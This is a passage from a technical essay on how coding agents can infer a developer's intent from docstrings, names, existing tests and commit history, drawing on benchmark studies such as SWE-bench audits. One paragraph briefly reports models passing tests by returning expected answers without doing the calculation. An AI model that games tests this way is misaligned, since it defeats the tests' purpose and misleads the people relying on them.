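Higher levels give stronger guarantees but take more work, and a formal specification can still be wrong. Lahiri notes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. Without asking the user, we can still measure its soundness (whether it accepts correct behaviour) and its completeness (whether it rejects incorrect behaviour). We can estimate completeness by altering known correct results and counting how many of the altered versions the specification rejects.

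For the Rome number, the correct result is `+390612345678`. Suppose we make three wrong versions of it, one without the plus sign, one with the country code changed to 33, and one without the zero after 39. The postcondition in the first test rejects the first two but accepts the third, so its completeness on this small sample is two out of three. The Italian test rejects all three, but it isn't fully sound. People sometimes write `0039` for `+39`, and an improved function that recognised this prefix would fail the test.

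Experts can miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

Lahiri suggests starting with low-effort checks where people or models are likely to interpret a request differently. The TiCoder system does this by showing users tests on which candidate programs give different results. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. For `normalize_phone`, one test with a Rome phone number would probably be more useful than a proof that every result starts with a plus sign.

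It also helps to record where each condition came from. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), contracts for agents' tools cite the text behind each condition, where such text exists. They also include checkable frame properties, which require everything outside the tool's described effect to stay the same. A similar record for `normalize_phone` would show a reviewer that the docstring supports the plus sign, while the Italian zero is based on other evidence.

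### Conditions on the input

A precondition is a condition that a function's inputs must meet, such as a number being positive. Task descriptions often leave preconditions out, and the usual tests of AI-written code don't reveal whether the code enforces them. For example, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added preconditions to a set of programming problems but used them to filter out invalid test inputs, so a program could get full marks whatever it did with an invalid input.

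*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how model-written programs handle inputs that violate a problem's preconditions. Five open-source models solved 75% to 82% of the problems by the usual measure, but with ordinary prompts none of their programs enforced the preconditions. When the prompt stated the preconditions, 23% to 41% of the programs enforced them.

The 0% figure overstates the problem, since the ordinary prompts often left the preconditions implicit. Many programmers also expect the caller to supply valid input, so a function without these checks isn't necessarily wrong. The 23% to 41% is more worrying, because in those cases the models were given the requirement.

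Even a written precondition can be unclear. Blasi and colleagues found a Javadoc comment that lists "must not be null" as a requirement on an input and, on the next line, the particular error the function raises if the input is null. Callers may be allowed to pass null and rely on getting that error, or they may be forbidden to pass null, which would leave a later version free to do something else. Blasi and colleagues conclude that there is no way to know which the designers meant.

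The docstring of `normalize_phone` makes it clearer that returning `None` for bad input is part of the function's job. Other code may therefore depend on it, and an agent that raised an error instead, because that seemed cleaner, could break that code.

### When there is no docstring

In the benchmark *ReCUBE* (2026), 54.4% of functions had no docstring and 27.5% had only a one-line description. Only 10.9% had detailed docstrings covering inputs, results, examples and errors.

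*From Context to Intent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do at completing Python functions without a docstring. The models had to work from the function's signature, the file name and the code above it. GPT-4o's first attempt passed the tests for 29.6% of functions, compared with 42.6% when it also had the original docstring. In one example, a model had to complete `serialize_data`, a function that turns data into text. A `v1` version tag in the surrounding code implied that older systems needed XML, but the model missed this clue and produced JSON, a more common format.

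Li and colleagues then trained smaller models to infer the missing docstring before writing the code. Each model first looks at the names of the file, the function and its inputs. Next, it works out what the code above already does and what remains. Finally, it writes a docstring and completes the function to match. The table gives the results for CodeLlama-13B.

| What the model had or did | Functions completed correctly |
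| --- | --- |
| Names and preceding code only | 19.0% |
| The same, with a prompt to write a docstring first | 19.3% |
| The same, after training to infer the docstring step by step | 27.8% |
| The same, with a simulated user choosing and correcting the docstring | 30.7% |
| The original docstring | 35.2% |

Training CodeLlama closed about half the gap between having no docstring and having the original, so the names and the preceding code must have held much of the missing information. Simply asking the model to write a docstring made almost no difference. CodeLlama is old and fairly small, and current agents probably make better use of such clues without special training.

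An agent in a real repository can also read the code that calls a function. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can distort benchmarks. In many benchmarks, a function is deleted and a model must rewrite it, but its callers and tests stay in place, which can give away the answer. In real work, a new function wouldn't have callers yet, but an existing one such as `normalize_phone` does, and an agent should read them.

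### What names are evidence of

A name can be evidence of how a team likes to write code and of what a function is supposed to do. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, studied the first kind of evidence. Their tool, Naturalize, scores a name by how predictable it is in its own codebase. It splits a piece of code y into N tokens (words and symbols) and computes

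score(y) = (1/N) × log P(y)

P(y) is the probability of that sequence of tokens, estimated from how often each token follows the few before it in the rest of the codebase. To judge a name, the tool replaces it with names that appear in similar places and compares the scores.

Suppose that 90% of similar functions in a codebase use `raw` for text a user typed, and 10% use `s`. If the name appears once in a ten-token snippet and the other tokens' probabilities are the same either way, `raw` scores higher than `s` by log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 10, or about 0.22. Naturalize suggests a change only if the difference exceeds a threshold, so it makes no suggestion when a team has no clear habit.

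This could lead the tool to replace every unusual name with a common one. Allamanis and colleagues wanted to keep unusual names in unusual places, since such names often mark unusual behaviour. They replaced all rare names in the training code with a single "unknown" token, which the tool scores alongside ordinary names. If the surrounding code resembles other places where programmers used rare names, "unknown" scores highest and the tool keeps the existing name.

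When the researchers altered names in existing code, the tool's top suggestions restored the originals with 94% accuracy. They also sent 18 sets of changes based on its suggestions to five open-source projects, which accepted 14. So a codebase can be good evidence of how its developers want a new variable named, but a predictable name may still describe the function badly.

A name is riskier evidence of behaviour. "Normalize" usually means putting something into a standard form, so normalizing it again should change nothing. But `normalize_phone` adds a second country code when run on its own output. An agent might reasonably suspect a bug, but the docstring doesn't specify what should happen to numbers that already have a country code.

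Maaz and colleagues' agent made a mistake of this kind with `LookupDict`, a class in the Python library requests. The class is built on Python's dictionary type and has "dict" in its name, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. It didn't, and the agent reported a bug. Someone had raised the same issue in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class wasn't meant to work like a dictionary.

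In another case, the agent found a real bug through the name of a function, `item_hash`. The function should produce short codes that distinguish different values, but it gave every list the same code. The name fitted the function's purpose, and a hash that can't tell lists apart is of little use. Before changing a function because of its name, an agent should check that the function's callers need the behaviour the name suggests.

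### When the prose and the code disagree

Developers often change code without updating the comments. Tan and colleagues describe two mismatches that looked almost the same. In a Linux driver, a comment said that callers of `reset_hardware` must hold a lock, and one caller didn't. The comment was right, and the developers fixed the code. A comment in Mozilla required the same of callers of `ConvertToSID`, but one caller released the lock first. That code was correct, and a developer replied that the comment should have been removed.

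An outdated comment can also cause new bugs. Another Mozilla comment gave the wrong way to free some memory, and a programmer followed it.

iComment found 60 real mismatches, about three for every hundred rules it extracted. This isn't a rate for comments in general, because the tool covered only rules about locks and function calls, and one rule can apply in many places. Tan and colleagues judged that the code was wrong in 33 cases and the comment in 27. Developers had confirmed 19 of these errors, 12 in the code and seven in the comments. Of all the mismatches the tool reported, 38.8% were false alarms.

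*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) used tests to check Javadoc comments about null values and found 29 more mismatches between comments and code in seven projects. Here too, either the comment or the code could be wrong, so an agent that always trusted one over the other would often make mistakes.

A method's name and code can show that its documentation is wrong. Jdoctor exposed a mistake in Guava, a Java library, where the documentation of the method `matchesNoneOf` described it as returning true if every character matched. Both the name and the code contradicted this description, which was probably a copy-and-paste error.

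Coding agents don't seem to make such comparisons often unprompted. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 recorded sessions and found no case where an agent explicitly used documentation to check whether code was correct. They looked at documentation files, not docstrings, which an agent sees whenever it reads the code. In a separate set of changes proposed by agents, when a change altered both code and documentation over several commits, the code changed first 4.7 times as often as the documentation did.

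This order matters because a comment is most useful when it is independent of the code. If an agent writes a function and then describes it in a docstring, a mistake in the function is likely to end up in the docstring too, so their agreement is weak evidence that the function is right.

Suppose `normalize_phone` still had its docstring, but the code raised an error for bad input instead of returning `None`. An agent couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether to change the docstring or the code. If the callers check for `None`, the docstring probably still describes what they need, but if they catch the error, the docstring is probably out of date.

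As a rough illustration, iComment's split of 33 to 27 gives a starting probability of 0.55 that the code is wrong. If callers that check for `None` are four times as likely when the docstring is right as when it is outdated, finding them raises this probability to 0.83. Even then, the developer asked for a faster and cleaner function, and may not know about the mismatch. The agent should usually keep the present behaviour and report the mismatch, since changing how the function handles bad input could break a caller that has adapted to the error.

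## Existing tests

A test can settle a question that prose leaves open. The docstring of `normalize_phone` doesn't define "international form", but the repository's one test gives the exact result for one number:

```python
def test_french_number():
    assert normalize_phone("01 23 45 67 89", "FR") == "+33123456789"
```

The comparison after `assert` is the test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the observed behaviour is correct. The test does not specify the behaviour for any other phone number.

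### What a passing test leaves open

Many different functions can pass a test on a single input. All four versions in this table pass the French test:

| Version of the function | French `01 23 45 67 89` | Rome `06 1234 5678` | Italian mobile `312 345 6789` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present function | `+33123456789` | `+390612345678` | `+393123456789` |
| Drops a leading zero in every country | `+33123456789` | `+39612345678` | `+393123456789` |
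| Drops the first digit, whatever it is | `+33123456789` | `+39612345678` | `+39123456789` |
| Always returns the same French number | `+33123456789` | `+33123456789` | `+33123456789` |

Deleting the Italian branch produces the version in the second row, so an agent could run the tests afterwards and report that its cleanup changed nothing.

The same problem occurs in program synthesis, where a computer writes a program from a description or some examples. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that received one example, in which "Richard Feynman" became "Mr Feynman". The system avoided fixed text where it could, so it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard". The resulting program turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

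Models sometimes pass tests in ways that defeat the tests' evident purpose, for instance by returning the expected answers without doing the calculation. Honest solutions can also fall short in ways that no test checks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and with feedback they would probably have had more changes accepted.

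### Requirements and recordings

People write some tests because the program must behave in a certain way, and others because they want to know when its behaviour changes. For the second purpose, it's enough to run the program and copy the result into the test. Suppose the repository also contained this line:

```python
assert normalize_phone("+33 1 23 45 67 89", "FR") == "+3333123456789"
```

The test would pass today, but its expected result contains the doubled country code, so whoever wrote it almost certainly copied the value from the function's output. An agent that treated this line as a requirement would preserve the bug.

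Under the noisy-choice formula, a test whose expected value was copied from the program's output is no evidence that anyone wants that result, because the person copying it would have written the same test either way. The test may still help an agent that is making the function faster, because it catches accidental changes, but it isn't a good reason to refuse a request to fix the behaviour.

Some tools generate tests that only or mostly record what a program currently does. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, explain that EvoSuite generates Java tests on the assumption that the current program is correct. If the program has a bug, some of the tests are likely to be wrong too. EvoSuite's tests are fairly easy to recognise because it gives tests and variables meaningless names.

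With other tests, an agent has to look for clues about whether someone intended the expected result. A name like `test_rome_number_keeps_zero`, unlike `test_17`, gives a reason for the result. An expected value that matches a published standard, or that someone could work out by hand, probably has a source outside the program. A test that compares an entire page of output with a saved copy probably checks many details that nobody chose. If a test failed before a repair and passed afterwards, somebody wanted the new behaviour enough to change the program.

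None of these clues is decisive. A programmer can copy the program's output into a test as the expected value and give the test a sensible name, so the agent should also check whether the docstring or the function's callers support that value.

### Reading an example as an informative choice

Whoever wrote a test also chose its input, and that choice can be evidence about cases the test doesn't cover. Pragmatic program synthesis applies this idea to the examples a user provides. The synthesizer takes into account why the user chose these examples over others, as a pragmatic listener does with a speaker's choice of sentence.

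In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2023), a user wants a pattern that matches the phone number (123)456-7890. A pattern that matches every possible text would be technically correct and useless. The paper works through a smaller case, with four patterns and four strings that a user could give as examples:

| String | A: a single 0 | B: one or more 0s, then one 1 | C: two 0s, then one or more 1s | D: one or more 0s, then any number of 1s or none |
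| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Fits | – | – | Fits |
| 00 | – | – | – | Fits |
| 01 | – | Fits | – | Fits |
| 001 | – | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Suppose the user gives the string 01. A literal listener treats every pattern that fits as equally likely, so B and D each get a probability of 0.5.

A pragmatic listener imagines a user who picks examples that would help the literal listener guess correctly:

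P(example | pattern) ∝ P_literal(pattern | example)

This is the noisy-choice formula with β at 1, where the value of an example is the logarithm of the literal listener's chance of guessing correctly. A user who wants B can give 01, which leads to a correct guess half the time, or 001, which does so a third of the time. The probability that this user gives 01 is ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓), or 0.6. A user who wants D has four options, including 00, which fits no other pattern, so the probability that this user gives 01 is ½ ÷ (½ + 1 + ½ + ⅓), or about 0.21.

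The string 01 fits both B and D, but someone who wanted D would probably have shown that the 1 is optional. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives B a posterior of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.21), or about 0.74.

Pu, Ellis and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 48 people, who had to get a simulated robot to reproduce patterns on a grid by placing a few symbols. After each symbol, the robot showed its best guess from 17,976 possible programs. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. Several said they marked the corners or edges of a pattern and let the pragmatic robot infer its size. With the literal robot, they also had to mark blank cells.

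An agent still can't infer from the lack of a test that the Italian zero is unimportant. Suppose one rule keeps the zero for Italy and another drops it everywhere, and the author could test either a French or an Italian number. The French test fits both rules, while an Italian test would fit only one. Under either rule, an informative author would choose the French number with probability ½ ÷ (½ + 1), or one third, so the posterior for each rule stays at 0.5. The author most likely wasn't thinking about Italy, just as the designer of a proxy reward may not have thought about lava.

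Unlike the people in the experiment, test authors usually want to catch mistakes, and they may copy an input from a bug report. They don't see a reader's guess after each test, so they have no reason to add an example that would correct it.

### What DevIntent measures

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, studied how often a program passes a stated test but violates an intention that the request left out. They took 49 short Python problems and removed some requirements from each description. One stated test checked what remained, and one to three hidden tests checked what they had removed. For each problem, they calculated

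intent violation rate = solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test ÷ solutions that pass the stated test

They then averaged the rates, leaving out problems for which no solution passed the stated test. Each model wrote five solutions per problem.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
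| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems included in the rate | 47 | 46 |

The intervals overlap, and the study can't establish which model did better. But both rates are high, and what they mean depends on the hidden requirements. These are four of them:

| Request | Stated test | Hidden requirement | Solutions that met it, of those that passed the stated test |
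| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the prime factors of a number | 13 gives [13] | Ascending order | All |
| Return the unique elements of a list | [−2, 4, 4, 6, 6] gives [−2, 4, 6] | Ascending order | None |
| Return a sorted copy of a list | [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5] gives [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | Descending order if the first and last elements have an even sum | None |
| Swap upper and lower case, leaving other characters unchanged | `#a@C` gives `#A@c` | Reverse the text if it has no letters | None |

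Ascending order is a reasonable default for prime factors, and the usual method of finding them produces that order. It is a less obvious choice for unique elements, since many people would prefer to keep the original order. Both orders give the same result on the stated test because its input is already sorted.

Nobody could infer the last two requirements from the request and the stated test. A pragmatic reader would probably be even more confident of the wrong answer, since an author who wanted text with no letters to be reversed could easily have given `1234` as an example. The request also asks for other characters to stay unchanged, which suggests that `1234` should be returned as is. A model that met this hidden requirement without further information would be wrong for almost every other user.

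The violation rates count both missed defaults and violations of rules that no reader could have known, and Haing and colleagues don't report the two separately. The definition of intent also reflects one person's judgement. For nearly all the problems, either every solution that passed the stated test violated the intent or none did. Haing and colleagues take this as a sign that the violations are systematic, which seems right, but a model that never had the necessary information would also fail every time.

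The models also may not have seen the stated tests. Haing and colleagues say they gave the models the test along with the shortened request, but the prompt template they print contains only the request. GPT-4.1 failed the stated test for unique elements in two of five attempts, which would be surprising if the test had been in its prompt. If the models didn't have the tests, the experiment measured how they fill gaps in a request and provides no evidence about how well they read tests.

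### Tests that reject correct work

Hidden tests can also contain requirements that nobody meant to hide. SWE-bench grades an agent's code change with the tests from the original human solution. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024, partly because the original tests were often so specific that they rejected correct solutions. Engineers screened the tasks, but many problems remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention.

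One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the request. Working solutions that used a different name failed before the tests could check any diagrams. Another task described one bug in `nthroot_mod`, a mathematical function, but the original developer had fixed three bugs in the same change, and the tests covered all three.

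The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which its model often failed. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may contain more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an error rate of only 5% to 10%, partly because maintainers had accepted the original solutions. But maintainers may have accepted a solution without checking that the bug report mentions everything the tests check.

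A model can pass such a test without inferring anything. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter. It had probably learned this in training, so its success is weak evidence that an agent could work out the requirement from the repository.

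OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the reviewers distinguished gaps that an agent can fill by studying nearby code and the project's conventions from requirements it can't reasonably infer. Only the second kind makes a task unfair. According to the article, many tests are too strict because they were written to check one particular change after developers had discussed it, often at length. These tests didn't need to accept every other correct solution.

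A short addition to the request is often enough to fix a task whose tests check an unstated requirement. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, classified 141 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as having such tests. They repaired 119, mostly by adding an exact value, name or order to the instructions. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but agents following the instructions returned "Sample.app". Once the instructions mentioned removing ".app", all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. Dan and colleagues discarded the other 22 tasks, because some tests checked how the original developer happened to write the code, and stating that would have given away the solution.

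*TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, even though the benchmark's authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them.

In everyday work, an agent can usually read the existing tests. If one imports `get_annotation`, the agent knows to use that name, even if the name is arbitrary and would be unfair to require in a hidden test.

### Tests written by models

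Language models now write many tests, often by reading the code under test. This makes it hard for them to separate what the code does from what it should do. Konstantinou and colleagues gave four models correct assertions about Java programs and asked whether each assertion was correct. With the whole class and its documentation available, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of them when the code was right, but only 47% when the researchers had added a bug. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with meaningless ones reduced accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, so the models had been using the names to identify the intended behaviour.

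*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used newer models and real bugs. One bug was in a Java function that compares pieces of text. The function should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when the program stores them as different types, but the buggy version didn't. A model that read the buggy version wrote a test asserting that the two were unequal.

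The researchers then had the model write a docstring describing what the function was meant to do, and used only the docstring to write the test. The new test correctly required the two to be equal, which exposed the bug. The table gives averages for 11 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| What the model had when writing tests | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
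| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and a docstring derived from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The derived docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are low because most tests don't touch the bug. Adding the docstring made little difference unless the faulty code was removed. The models that were best at writing bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write more tests that asserted the buggy behavior when they had faulty code.

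Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from three Python projects. They introduced small faults that the existing tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed only if the fault was present, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. The procedure makes this result more likely, because the model revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of attempts. Many test generators work the same way.

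In one case, a fault in the scientific library SciPy made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that required faulty behavior expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of those that exposed a fault. An agent should therefore be suspicious of a test that requires an ordinary call to fail.

A test's age is weak evidence that the behavior it checks for is correct. Charoosaei and colleagues studied tests that locked in a fault, meaning that they would fail if someone repaired it. When they reapplied each fault to later versions of the project, 83% to 91% of these tests still locked it in at the end of the history they studied. Nearly all the rest stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

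Model-written tests can also find bugs that people miss. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), models given relevant project information wrote tests that detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for existing human tests. The comparison favours the models, because their tests were written for a bug fix, while the human tests were general-purpose. The result still suggests that a model can do much better when it has evidence of intent besides the code.

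Many agent-written tests check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched 86,156 sets of changes to test files, from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, for comparisons and other checks. They classified 80.2% of the sets as having a weak oracle or none. The weak category includes tests that only check that a result exists. For example, a test for `normalize_phone` could run it on a Rome number and check only that the result isn't `None`. That test would pass whether or not the function kept the zero.

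The 80.2% probably overstates the problem, because an existing file may have good checks outside the changed lines, where the search couldn't find them. In newly created test files, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better. Even an oracle classified as strong can be wrong, because the search didn't check whether the value a test compared its result with was right.

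An agent that adds an Italian test to `normalize_phone` should therefore take the expected value from the numbering rules, not from the function's output. To also record behaviour it doesn't understand, such as the doubled country code, it can put "current behaviour" in the test's name. A developer who later fixes the bug will then know that the failing test only recorded what the function used to do.

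## Commit history and review discussions

Programmers can use a test's name to explain why they expect a certain value, but they usually give their reasons in commit messages and in the discussions around a change. The current files show only the end result of all the changes. The history also shows the order of the changes, their stated purposes, which ones someone later reverted, and which files changed together.

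Commit history helps us identify the options the programmer had, which the noisy-choice formula requires and which we can only guess from the current code. A commit shows the code before and after a decision, so we always know one option the programmer rejected, which was to leave the old code alone. A reverted attempt is another rejected option.

### From an odd line to its reason

In Git, the system most programmers use to store history, an agent can trace the Italian branch of `normalize_phone` with four commands. Here `phones.py` is the file and `abc123` stands for the commit that turns up:

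```
git blame -L :normalize_phone phones.py
git show abc123
git log -S 'country == "IT"' -- phones.py
git log -L :normalize_phone:phones.py
```

`git blame` lists the last commit that changed each line of the function. `git show` prints that commit's message, "fix IT numbers: billing calls failed without the 0", and its diff, which shows that the function used to drop the leading zero for every country.

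`git blame` shows the last commit to change each line, which may only have re-indented it. The search with `-S` avoids this problem by listing the commits that added or removed a given piece of text. It also finds deleted code, which `git blame` doesn't show. The final command prints every change to the function, so the agent can check what happened to the branch afterwards.

The message shows that real calls failed, but not how many, or whether anyone considered another fix. Those details are more likely to be in an issue, which is a bug report or request discussed on the project's website. This message has no issue number, so the agent would have to look for issues that mention the commit, or for complaints about Italian calls posted just before it. Some of what it finds will be irrelevant. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and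 colleagues (2026) collected 114 issues and pull requests linked to 63 commits in five Java projects. Of those 114, 41 were mainly about a different change.

Sun and colleagues also describe a commit in OkHttp, a library that Java programs use to communicate with web servers. The commit message is "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. The message gives no reason for the change, but the reasons are in two linked issues. The feature wasn't safe to use from several threads at once, and it could crash the program. One issue also discusses workarounds until a permanent fix in Android became widely available. An agent that had only the message might restore the feature and bring back the crashes.

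The last step is to check whether later commits kept, narrowed or reverted the change. For the Italian branch, the agent might find any of these:

| Later history | What it suggests about the branch |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has edited the function since | Very little, because nobody had occasion to reconsider it |
| Someone rewrote the function and kept the branch | A second person probably thought it was needed |
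| Someone limited the branch to landline numbers | The need is real but narrower than the first fix assumed |
| Someone deleted the branch and a later commit restored it | Deleting it caused trouble that people noticed |
| Someone removed Italy from the billing system | The original reason may be gone |

The agent should keep the zero even if there are no later edits, because the message records a failure and Italy's numbering rule still holds. But the message gives no reason to keep the odd way the code removes the zero and puts it back, so the agent can tidy the branch as long as Italian numbers come out the same.

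An agent often starts with a symptom rather than a line of code. In *SWE-Time*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 631 reports of something that had stopped working, along with the project's history, and asked which commit broke it. The best of 15 agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, found the commit in 61.2% of cases. On a sample of 300 cases, its score fell from 62.0% to 28.0% when it could see the sequence of commits and their metadata but not the old code. Commit messages are useful for explaining a commit, but a keyword search of them ranked the right commit first in only 2.3% of cases.

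### Files that change together

Sometimes two files have to change together even though neither mentions the other. Co-change mining finds such pairs by counting the commits that change both files, using the same support and confidence measures as specification mining.

Suppose 20 commits changed `phones.py`, and 16 of them also changed `invoices.py`, which has its own code for printing phone numbers. The rule "when `phones.py` changes, `invoices.py` changes too" has a support of 16 and a confidence of 80%. If 160 commits changed `invoices.py`, the reverse rule has the same support but a confidence of only 10%. An agent that edits `phones.py` should therefore look at `invoices.py`, but the reverse is usually unnecessary.

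These counts are less reliable when commits mix unrelated changes. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied agent-written patches with a median of seven changed files. A single commit of that size adds 21 pairs of files to the count, even if the files changed for unrelated reasons. A commit that updates the copyright year in every file links each file to every other, so a miner should leave out very large commits.

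### How often developers state a reason

Sun and colleagues read the messages, discussions and code comments for their 63 commits and marked each sentence that explained something about the change. They distinguished the goal of a change (what it is meant to achieve) from the need for it (why anyone wanted that result).

| What people explained | Commits where it appeared anywhere | Commits where it appeared in the message |
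| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 61 | 60 |
| Need | 34 | 10 |
| Alternatives considered | 9 | 0 |

The researchers found no statement of the need for 29 of the 63 commits. Ordinary commit history probably states the need even less often, because Sun and colleagues had left out very large commits and those that mixed unrelated changes. The message about failed billing calls is unusually good by this standard.

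A language model can do some of this reading. The best version of Sun and colleagues' tool found 93.2% of the sentences that stated a goal, need or alternative, but only about half of the labels it assigned were correct. That error rate is tolerable if the agent only uses the labels to decide what to read closely.

Projects also differ a lot in how often their commit messages give reasons. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that almost all commit messages contain some rationale in the part of Linux that stops programs when memory runs out. It used a looser standard, under which one sentence of any kind of rationale was enough. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) notes that developers sometimes leave out the reason when it is common sense or when the change explains itself, but a reason that is obvious to the author may not be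 obvious to someone who reads the message five years later.

### What agents gain from history

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, gave a repair agent information from the last commit that changed the faulty code, and compared it with the same agent without this information. They tried three forms of history: the names of all functions in the files that the commit changed, the faulty function before and after the commit, and the commit's full set of changes. The list of names is crude co-change evidence, based on one commit.

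On 854 Java bugs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the strongest of the three models, fixed 522 without history and 545 with the most useful form of history, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the weakest, went from 129 to 212. In these runs the agent was given the exact faulty lines. Shi and colleagues then used an automatic tool to find the faulty lines, but its ten suggestions included a line that the developers had changed for only about 30% of the bugs. With this tool, the most useful form of history gave a significant gain in only one of six comparisons, probably because tracing the history of the wrong line leads to an unrelated commit.

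DeepSeek fixed 684 of the Java bugs in at least one of three attempts, each with a different form of history. But the agent without history had only one attempt, and it also fixed many bugs that each version with history missed. All three forms consisted of old code, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of stated reasons.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, did include reasons. Their agent could search the messages of up to 7,000 earlier commits, read the linked issues, and consult summaries of the files that developers edited most. Its task was to find the files that needed changing. It did better overall, but in projects with fewer than 10,000 commits its success rate fell from 67.4% to 54.3%. (There were only 46 such tasks.)

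Jiang and colleagues tested whether commit history helps one agent repair a patch in which another agent had broken something. A model first split each large patch into small commits with messages, making sure the code could still run after each one. The researchers then used `git bisect`, which tests a version from the middle of the history and keeps halving the range until it reaches the commit that broke the test. The repairing agent received the new history and the suspect commit.

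| Experiment | Model | Success without history | Success with history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues, Java bugs with known locations | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| The same | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, finding the right files | GPT-4o | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, repairing agents' patches | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30.8% | 36.0% |
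| The same | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| The same | GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

All six models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment fixed the original failures more often when they had the history, but five also broke other things more often. Models that already did well without the history mostly gained less from it.

In one case, a commit message helped a model preserve an unstated requirement. A patch to pydantic-xml, a library for reading XML files, had added a call that marked each piece of input as processed. The call also erased the piece, and it came before the code that read the piece. Without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next deleted the call, which fixed one test and broke three others. In an attempt with the history, it learned from the commit message that processed pieces should no longer count as unexpected input, so it kept the call and moved it after the code that read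 the piece.

Any measured gain from history could come from a leak, because a benchmark built from old bugs may accidentally include later commits, one of which may be the fix. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that such a leak in SWE-Bench Pro raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), removing later commits from another benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 percentage points, and none of the eight models scored higher afterwards. Wang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both kept later commits away from their agents.

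### Whether agents look without being told

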